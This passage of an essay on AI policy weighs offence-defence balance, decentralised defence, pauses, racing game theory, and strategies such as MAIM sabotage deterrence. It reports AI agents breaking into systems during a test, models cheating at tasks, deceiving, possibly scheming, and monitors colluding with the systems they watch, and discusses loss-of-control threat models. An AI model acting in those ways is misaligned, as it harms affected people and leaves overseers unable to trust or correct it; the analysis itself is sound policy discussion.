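Whether Hayek or Bostrom is right depends mostly on what strategists call the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. One rough measure is how much defenders must spend to offset an extra dollar spent on attack. If they need only a few cents, it is fairly safe to let everyone have the technology, but if they need a hundred dollars, a handful of attackers can outweigh a large and well-meaning majority.

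Cybersecurity has an encouraging precedent. Fuzzers are programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into other software until something breaks, and they find faults on a scale no human could match. Criminals could download them as easily as anyone else, but Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that fuzzers became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing. Once a developer has fixed a fault, it can copy the fix to a million machines for almost nothing.

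Software fixes work only if someone installs them. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry malware exploited two months later, but WannaCry still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Barak expects AI to help a lot with this kind of routine work, since even a small hospital could afford AI agents that install fixes and monitor its network overnight. He thinks AI will eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity but warns that attackers may adopt it sooner.

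Biology is less encouraging. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes how researchers accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and how later work produced a virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. A virus spreads by copying itself, but people have to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but Britain did not begin vaccinating the public until December.

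Starting an epidemic takes more work than hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed. It later killed people with nerve gas. This is only one old case, and the scientist Michael Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop today.

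Current evidence does not settle whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in cybersecurity or biology. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents show that AI systems can already defeat defences that are presumably better than those of most schools and hospitals. They do not show who will have the advantage once defenders have used the same systems to find and fix their own faults. Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about the long run but still expect a rough transition. No known AI-assisted attack has tested biological defences in a comparable way, and Barak admits that the balance there is less clear to him.

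The same AI model often has both skill with software and knowledge of biological viruses, so companies can't easily spread the first while holding back the second. Developers train models to refuse dangerous biological requests. Barak sees these refusals as a way to delay misuse, because open models keep improving and nobody can block access to the information forever.

### Building defences instead of holding AI back

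Some critics want to actively shift the balance between attack and defence. Buterin first proposed this in late 2023, in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He calls his programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect better than they destroy, such as air filters, rapid vaccine production and software mathematically proved correct. He also thinks they should prefer technologies that do not give a central authority more power.

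Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation depend on each other. When defence is easy, people can live as they like without a protector, but when it is hard, he expects a period of fighting and then rule by the strongest. On this view, decentralisation depends on having the right technology, and a society can lose it by building the wrong things. He criticises people who want to speed up AI and decentralise it but ignore defence. He says they may avoid a human dictatorship, but they have no good answer to the possibility that AI disempowers everyone.

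Builders might not cooperate. The LessWrong post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the programme relies on people choosing to build only the right technologies, and on a culture that keeps rewarding them for it, even though incentives usually shape culture. A company that can make more money from a general-purpose AI agent than from an air filter will probably build the agent. Bostrom's similar principle explicitly includes slowing down dangerous technology. That doesn't depend on everyone's goodwill, but it again raises the question of who would do the slowing.

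The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) support similar policies from a different starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and regard an AI takeover as speculative. They prefer *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to *non-proliferation*, which means limiting how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Non-proliferation includes licences for developers, export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

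Advocates of decentralisation object that a society relying on non-proliferation depends on a single barrier. A thief might steal a model's parameters, or a cheaper training method might give everyone the same capability, and a government that had neglected other defences would have little protection. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies selling AI. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same model, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows.

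Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if they are wrong, some of their measures, such as open model releases and wide access to AI for defence, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Others, such as warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in any case. They recommend pursuing the riskier measures cautiously and being ready to change course. It is doubtful that a government could do so in time, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

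Resilience also needs a competent state. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have underinvested in it, because it requires money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, while an executive order against a few AI companies is easier. An advocate could reply that this is a reason for a slowdown, since slow institutions need the time. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, though they expect delays to provide at most a few months.

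Kapoor and Narayanan do accept some kinds of central control. They and Barak want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone. All four would place controls on the physical materials a biological attacker needs, and Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly to placing them on AI models.

### Rivals that check one another

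In 1788 James Madison defended the separation of powers by writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Some critics hope that competition will provide a similar check on AI. Customers can leave a company whose models misbehave, states can resist another state that becomes too strong, and one AI system can expose another's misbehaviour.

Competition between companies works best against faults that customers notice, and does little about a small risk that a company imposes on everyone. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades because drivers liked how their engines ran, and competition did not protect the people who breathed the fumes. Anthropic gave a related reason for wanting an option to pause, saying that without global coordination, companies have to make difficult decisions about safety under competitive pressure. Competition between states leads to the security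 dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe.

Using AI systems to watch other AI systems is more promising. If each monitor has an even chance of noticing misbehaviour, five monitors that fail independently would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But adding monitors won't help if they all collude with the system they are watching.

Barak thinks that current models would not collude in this way, because their failures still relate to their assigned tasks. A model may cheat at a task or break an obvious rule to finish it, but it generally does not pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated aim. A monitor with a different task therefore has no reason to cover for it. OpenAI's agents broadly fit this description in July, as they were still pursuing their assigned test. Agents that share a task can still have a reason to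 help one another, though, so this safeguard depends heavily on keeping the monitor's task separate. Barak acknowledges that models may start to scheme as they improve, and that testing for scheming will become harder. Monitors can also fail together unintentionally if developers train them on similar data that leaves them with the same blind spots.

Having AI systems check one another is meant to guard against systems that disobey. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient and very powerful system could do great harm on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult. He thinks the basic issue is how much power AI gives to anyone, human or machine. If he is right, such checks deal with only part of the danger.

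### The danger in the power to stop

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, which he shared in May 2023, Cowen complained that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Kapoor and Narayanan make this complaint more precise. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. A compulsory pause would clearly restrict people before any harm had appeared. It would arguably also burden people who are not responsible, though advocates would answer that laboratories building a dangerous system are responsible for the danger. It need not bypass the normal processes of government, since Congress could debate and pass it like any other law.

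Advocates of decentralisation cite encryption as a historical warning. The US government restricted its export, proposed giving officials a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. After courts and later administrations rolled these restrictions back, encryption made online banking and shopping possible. It also helped criminals hide, as officials had feared, but the benefits were much larger. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that a technology is too dangerous to share. But encryption could not have killed everyone, so it is weaker evidence about how to treat a technology that might.

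Buterin adds that the central authority is often dangerous itself. He thinks the most likely builders of a catastrophic superintelligence are armed forces, which governments usually exempt from their own safety rules. If so, a pause on civilian AI could stop the more careful developers while the most dangerous ones continue.

He nevertheless supports a kind of emergency brake. Asked what he would do if superintelligence were about five years away, he first suggested holding people legally liable for damage their AI causes. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. Each signature would cover all the chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme protects well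 against favouritism, but any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

A race to build AI can also concentrate power. Barak worries that a few people with access to the best AI could take over a democracy, helped by AIs working as officials who would never leak, resign or blow the whistle. Both racing and pausing could therefore threaten a free society, so critics of a pause need to show that the power to enforce it would be more dangerous than the power the winner of the race might gain.

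Smaller AI companies have a more immediate fear, that a freeze would protect the market leaders. Several competitors raised it with NPR after the heads of leading companies said in September 2026 that they supported slowing down (WKAR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models said his institute's model was about six months behind the leaders and that whoever was ahead when a freeze began would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to a "privately coordinated slowdown" that would favour laboratories with the most compute and capital. Both have a commercial interest in making these arguments, but Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, also thinks smaller rivals might have to sell themselves or close.

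Whether they are right depends on how the limit works. If everyone had to stop training, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If governments only banned going beyond today's best models, the institute could catch up, and the leaders would lose their advantage. Barak, who also worries about entrenchment, compares a pause to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favoured the states that had already tested bombs. He thinks the treaty was worth it, but that the comparison is weaker because AI has so many peaceful uses.

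In the same month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this will delay improvements to the subscriptions the plaintiffs pay for. If the companies did agree to this, good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court held that antitrust law did not allow that defence.

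Antitrust law complicates David Sacks's advice that frightened AI companies should just slow down. Each company can slow down alone, at the risk of losing customers to the others, but a joint agreement to do so could be illegal. A law that bound every developer would largely avoid this problem, but it would use the state power that Cowen distrusts.

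## The reply that racing endangers the country that races

The advocates' main answer to the national-security case is that racing to superintelligence endangers the country that races, even if it wins. They appeal to the country's own interests because defence planners work for one country and may feel entitled to put its interests ahead of humanity's. A government that slowed down for its own sake would also not need anyone to force it.

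### What a country has to survive in order to win

Katzke and Futerman made this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a month after the U.S.-China commission called for a Manhattan Project. They grant supporters of racing two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which would have to include a way round its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a country to face three dangers in trying to win the race: war with a rival, loss of control of the AI, and the end of democracy at home.

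The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons, and hope that the fighting stays limited. (MAIM, a proposed deterrence regime, would make it a policy to threaten such attacks.) Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the racing country might avoid this. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then they aren't racing and there is nobody to beat. It might keep the project secret, which they think unlikely because foreign intelligence could watch its power use, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals might hold off because they expect to win themselves, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Spies could also steal the work, as they did from the original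 Manhattan Project, which would let rivals keep up. Better security could prevent that, but it would give rivals more reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, have more doubts about a deliberate attack. They expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

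They also describe how a race could lead to a war that nobody planned. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state falling behind might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. These routes to war are more plausible than a planned strike on data centres, because they don't require any government to believe in superintelligence. But they come from military AI in general, and a halt to frontier training would remove only some of them.

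The second danger Katzke and Futerman list is loss of control. An AI that could overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower the country that built it, so anyone who predicts the first outcome can't dismiss the second. They argue that if AI does give a decisive advantage, losing control is more likely as well as more serious. A lead is decisive only if rivals can't catch up in time, so the system would have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by doing its own research. Methods that controlled last month's version might then fail on this month's, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. A race also draws people and money away from work on control.

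The point about severity is hard to deny, but the point about likelihood is weaker. It shows only that a sudden leap makes loss of control more likely, so a planner could accept all of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning and still put the probability at 1 per cent. They say that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they end the same part of their paper by calling the probability high.

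Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a different answer in 2024, arguing that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it at the critical moment and use the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and that Washington could then disarm or intimidate Beijing without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner's plan is coherent if the lead is large, but a country that races because it fears being overtaken is unlikely to feel that it can give up months of its lead.

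The last danger comes from winning the race, and it is close to Boaz Barak's worry that a few people with the best AI could take over a democracy. Whoever had a decisive advantage over other states, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over everyone else at home. Katzke and Futerman compare the AI's position to that of a soldier who receives an illegal order. The AI would have to put the constitution above its operators' instructions, and working out how to build one that does takes time and public debate, which a secret crash programme doesn't allow. This danger is the least specific to racing. A superintelligence that an international project built slowly would also give its managers enormous power, though there would be more time to agree on checks.

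Rendall and colleagues include losing the race, rather than domestic tyranny, among their three risks, since at most one country can win and it might not be America. Taken alone, this is a poor argument against racing, because critics want to hurry precisely because they fear losing. The argument is stronger if American racing would provoke a Chinese effort that would not otherwise happen. Whether it would depends on China's intentions.

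To get the victory it wants, a country has to arrive first and survive all these dangers, so the probabilities have to be multiplied together. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has a 70 per cent chance of arriving first, then a 90 per cent chance of having avoided war, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control and an 80 per cent chance of keeping its democracy. It would get that victory about 40 per cent of the time. A planner would still have to compare this with how the country would fare if it held back and its rival did not.

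### If the lead does not last

A critic could avoid much of this by giving up the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, addresses a more modest case for speed, in which governments drop safety rules now to gain an advantage over their rivals. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it needs three premises: a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

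Abiri rejects the first premise because AI methods spread within months. He disputes the second by citing a US pilot in which 67 per cent of participating companies said a federal framework for managing AI risk had streamlined their internal reviews. He also cites a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision, whose participants raised 15 per cent more funding. He notes that Chinese developers face binding rules too. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

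This evidence supports well-designed rules better than it supports a pause, which is meant to slow developers down. The Baidu example is evidence both for and against such rules. Six months is nearly all of America's lead, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, so a review that long would be a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the lead matters.

Together with *The Manhattan Trap*, though, Abiri's argument presents the critic with a dilemma. If a lead in AI is decisive, pursuing it invites attack and creates something that could overpower its owner, but if it isn't, there is much less to gain by taking risks for it. The critic's best reply is that the truth lies in between, and that better AI gives a country years of useful advantage in cyber defence or intelligence without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent. Much of what the Pentagon wants from AI is of this kind. Katzke and Futerman don't object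 to it, and say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a laboratory that trains a larger general-purpose model may be doing both.

### A worked example

How much the dangers of racing should change a government's decision depends on their size. In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. For each state, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −100. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Let *p* now stand for the chance of catastrophe if one state races, and *q* for the chance if both do.

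- A state that races alone gets 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, which is 10 − 110*p*.
- A state that holds back while its rival races gets −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is −10 − 90*p*.
- If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each gets −100*q*.

| Average result for one state | *p* = 5%, *q* = 8% | *p* = 20%, *q* = 25% | *p* = 20%, *q* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
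| It races, rival holds back | 4.5 | −12 | −12 |
| It holds back, rival races | −14.5 | −28 | −28 |
| Both race | −8 | −25 | −40 |

With risks of 5 and 8 per cent, racing is better whether the rival holds back (4.5 against 0) or races (−8 against −14.5). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up with −8 when they could have had 0. With 20 and 25 per cent, it is an assurance game, because a state does better to hold back if its rival does (0 against −12) and to race if its rival races (−25 against −28). With 20 and 40 per cent, holding back is better in both cases (0 against −12, and −28 against −40), so a state should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race.

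Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if *p* is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, because the game makes catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses almost the same game and gives a threshold of 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter there noted that some people might value winning far more, for instance because they hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. If winning were worth 100 in the game above, racing alone would be better than mutual restraint whenever *p* was below 50 per cent.

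How bad it is to lose doesn't affect that threshold, but it greatly affects how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. In the middle column, holding back is the better choice if the state thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, at −100, the state needs to be about 77 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which Washington regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. If Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, it will race because the first risk is smaller.

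They nevertheless think the real situation is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. With the planner's payoffs given earlier, under which a lost lead was almost permanent, that chance had to be greater than 91 per cent. Much of the disagreement about whether inspections could be good enough therefore comes from disagreement about the payoffs.

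### What the published models assume

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate game to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Two states each choose once between pausing and racing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins there is none. If no catastrophe occurs, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. A catastrophe does harm *C* to each state, and *C* can be much larger than 1. The model also includes the gap between the two states' capabilities and a measure of uncertainty, σ. The larger σ is, the less being ahead or skipping precautions improves a state's odds of winning.

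The result depends mainly on *C*. With equal capabilities, *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas make a mutual race the only stable outcome when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause is also stable, but the states have to trust each other to reach it. Above 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does. A smaller prize makes a pause easier, and reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

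The model also includes the case that critics fear, in which the leader does best to pause and the state behind does best to race. This happens when *C* lies between about 1.4 and 3.6, if the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. This partly answers Christian Catalini's question of why China would wait. In the model, China would wait if it considered catastrophe bad enough, but it would have to consider it worse than America did.

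Roussel and colleagues use "pause" in an unusual sense, because two pausing states in their model still compete and one still wins, only more slowly and without risk. Their result therefore supports developing superintelligence slowly and safely more than it supports prohibiting it. They also assume that pausing removes all the danger, whereas Jason Matheny and Shyam Sankar doubted at the Senate hearing that a pause would achieve much. The 15 per cent is their own judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. The work is a preprint, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the policy.

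Matheny's own organisation, RAND, has published a simpler model with a similar lesson. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. If *x* is the chance that a country developing at normal speed beats one that accelerates, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 30 per cent, that gain is 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 16, but cooperation can last if *c* is more.

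Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If so, a country whose rival accelerates already faces that danger and might as well accelerate too, so stopping alone is never the best choice. In the worked example, stopping alone was the best choice only because the second racer raised the risk from 20 to 40 per cent. A rise to 28 per cent or less would not have been enough. An advocate who wants America to stop whatever China does therefore has to show that two racers are much more dangerous than one, perhaps because each cuts corners to stay ahead of the other.

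In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. New weapons and the option of striking first make the rivalry worse, but adding shared existential risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation. Root finds that repeated choices strengthen the incentive to compete, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that they can help cooperation, provided that normal development brings large benefits in the meantime and superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

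All these models leave room for cooperation, which isn't very surprising. Each includes a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, and cooperation becomes attractive once that catastrophe is severe enough. The models can't measure the size of the actual risks.

### What leaders believe

A government must act on its own estimate of *p*, and it may learn that the estimate was wrong only when it is too late. Suppose the true risks are 20 and 40 per cent, but both governments believe they are 5 and 8. Both will race, each expecting an average result of −8. The true average is −40, and either would have done better to stop alone. So the race could go ahead even if advocates are right about the danger.

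Leaders' public statements suggest that their estimates vary widely. President Trump calls the alarm a hoax, which implies a *p* close to zero. The LessWrong essay reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, and that President Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control in a recent speech. Amodei and Musk have still spent years building more powerful systems. They may be in an assurance game in which nobody expects the others to stop, or they may believe that winning is worth a great deal. Either way, persuading leaders that the risk is 10 per cent may not be enough.

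Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear catastrophe, citing the 2023 pause letter, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The polls measure what Americans think, which may eventually influence a president, but he acts on his own estimate of the risk.

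Leaders may also think that their own programme is the safer one. Suppose each government believes that the risk is 5 per cent if it races alone and 20 per cent if its rival does. Racing alone is worth 4.5 to it, and holding back while the rival races is worth −28. If it puts the risk of a mutual race at 12.5 per cent, midway between the two, racing against a racing rival is worth −12.5. It will therefore race whether or not its rival does. In this example, fear of a careless rival more than doubles the benefit of answering a race with a race, from 6.5 points in the first column of the table to 15.5. Both governments can reason this way, even though at most one of them can have the safer programme.

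The remaining problem is that a state may misread its rival. In the middle column of the table, a state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 15 per cent will race, even if the rival was willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues think that Americans are prone to this mistake, since much of the talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes from technology companies that benefit from it. Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about the United States. They hear American officials say that nothing will matter if China wins, but the United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which a government set on winning at any cost would not do.

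Rendall and colleagues recommend that rival states share what they learn about safety, which needs little trust because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing helps if the two states are going to race anyway. In the worked example, reducing the risks from 20 and 25 per cent to 5 and 8 per cent improves the result of a mutual race from −25 to −8. But the same reduction would also turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and two states that had been holding back out of fear might start to race.

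Convincing only one government may not help either. If Beijing still puts the risks at 5 and 8 per cent, it will race whatever happens. Washington will then also race if it puts them at 20 and 25, and will stop alone, as Senator Rounds feared, if it puts them at 20 and 40. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger and knows that the other knows it too.

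## Plans that accept both the danger and the rivalry

Governments may not reach common knowledge of the risks in time, so several writers have asked what a state should do without it. They accept the advocates' claim that superintelligence could escape control and the critics' claim that rivals won't stop just because someone asks. They disagree about whether safety should come from a commanding lead, the threat of sabotage, or a treaty with inspectors.

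### Building a lead in order to spend it

Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, compared the AI debate of 2023 to the one about Covid-19. He thought developing vaccines very fast, with voluntary precautions in the meantime, was a better policy than the endless lockdowns some people had wanted or letting the virus spread, as others had wanted. For AI, he wanted a billion-dollar research effort on methods of control, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme. The precautions would be independent audits of powerful new models. If auditors found that a model could cause catastrophic damage, the laboratory would not release it until it passed safety checks.

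He began from a premise that defence planners could accept, that human-level AI would in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made. He concluded that the United States had to get there before China and control the technology at least as reliably as its nuclear arsenal. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within twenty years at about 5 per cent and said nobody had a convincing technical plan for controlling superhuman systems.

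He argued that arms control is stable only when countries cannot easily gain an advantage by cheating, which goes further than the usual objection that China would cheat on a treaty. The Cold War agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more would have gained little. But better chips and methods make powerful AI models easier to build every year, so if the leading developers halted, a cheat would need less and less to overtake them. This is a strong argument against a long halt but a much weaker one against a short halt. He objected to a six-month halt for a different reason, which was that developers would spend it preparing a bigger training run. But he thought a temporary pause might make sense later, once there was credible evidence of imminent danger and researchers could make better use of the time.

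In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner turned this into a full strategy in a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and thought millions of copies might then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. During that period, a country with a lead of a year or two could use some of that lead to work out how to control the systems, but a country two months ahead could not. He therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets far better, and he expected the government to take charge of AI development. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and others a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

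The plan requires a great deal of Washington and the laboratories, but nothing of Beijing until it has lost the race. This appeals to anyone who distrusts promises, though China would then have to trust a promise from an overwhelmingly stronger United States, which is the problem James Fearon described. The plan is most likely to fail when the United States has to use its lead to slow down. The president would have to order the slowdown just when the programme was succeeding, on evidence that experts might still dispute, and without knowing exactly how far behind China was. Following Michael Kuiken's rule never to rely on reassuring intelligence about China would mean not giving that order.

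### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that China would let America build such a lead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, the three expect that rivals would spot a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and might attack it. They add that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

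They are just as sceptical about a voluntary moratorium, because they expect each side to carry on in secret unless there is verification or a threat of force. Supporters of a moratorium often suggest stopping once a model shows a dangerous ability such as hacking, but armed forces want AI that can hack.

Their alternative to both is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which is supposed to work like this:

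1. A state begins a bid for dominance through AI. The most likely form is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.
2. Rival states detect the project through spying.
3. They threaten to sabotage it. They might start by secretly degrading the training of a model and, if that failed, go as far as attacking data centres physically.
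4. The first state expects to lose whatever it builds, so it doesn't try.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a recursion in which an AI that does research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that tried this at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control. Its rivals would be in danger along with everyone else if it did, and at its mercy if it didn't, so they have a reason to stop the project either way. A government therefore doesn't need to settle whether control would be lost before it threatens to stop a rival's project. On this basis, Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

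Besides deterrence, the strategy includes non-proliferation and competitiveness. Under non-proliferation, states would track advanced chips and protect the trained parameters of powerful models, mainly to keep them from terrorists. Under competitiveness, countries would adopt AI in their armed forces and make more chips at home, because so much of the supply comes from Taiwan. A state could therefore compete hard in using AI as long as it did not seek a monopoly on power.

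The threat of sabotage has to be fairly reliable to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful bid is worth 10 to a government, a sabotaged one is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. If *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the bid, trying is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 5*s*, or 10 − 15*s*, so the threat deters only if *s* is above two thirds. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project, a 50 per cent chance of daring to attack it once they notice, and a 70 per cent chance of stopping it if they attack, *s* is the product of the three, which is only 28 per cent. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 87 per cent for *s* to reach two thirds. A government that was afraid of losing control would be easier to deter.

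Detection is difficult because a recursion is software. A data centre full of AI researchers may look from outside like one that answers customers' questions, so a rival could miss the first or attack the second. Hendrycks and colleagues want more spying on rival projects and more openness about what data centres are doing. This is in some tension with their advice on protecting models, because a laboratory would have to be secure enough to stop terrorists from stealing its model, yet open enough for Chinese intelligence to see and damage its work.

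Escalation is a bigger problem. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it responded by putting more effort into a secret programme. Attacking a data centre in a country that has nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous than either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest clear ladders of escalation, so that each side knows which response follows which act, and data centres far from cities. Both would make a strike less likely to end in a general war. However, developers can recover most easily from the mildest attacks, because they save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one.

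It is also hard to decide where the red line should be. The natural candidate is the start of a full recursion, but laboratories automate research one task at a time. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and no foreign sabotage of an American laboratory has come to light in response. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, because people still direct much of the work and a government might not admit to an attack, but it does suggest that rivals could fail to act when the line is crossed. A red line can deter without being exact. NATO never told the Soviet Union precisely which attack would bring a nuclear reply, but everyone could recognise an invasion of West Germany. Hendrycks and colleagues class setting thresholds as a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clean solution, and regard preparing the cyberattacks as comparatively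 simple.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei agrees with Aschenbrenner that democracies need a lead, but he wants to start using it now, both because AI is speeding up its own development and because of the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

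Amodei also answers Jason Matheny, who had not seen how the United States would use a pause. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 either, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous ones. He compares research on those weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how those faults arise and how to correct them. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

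His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

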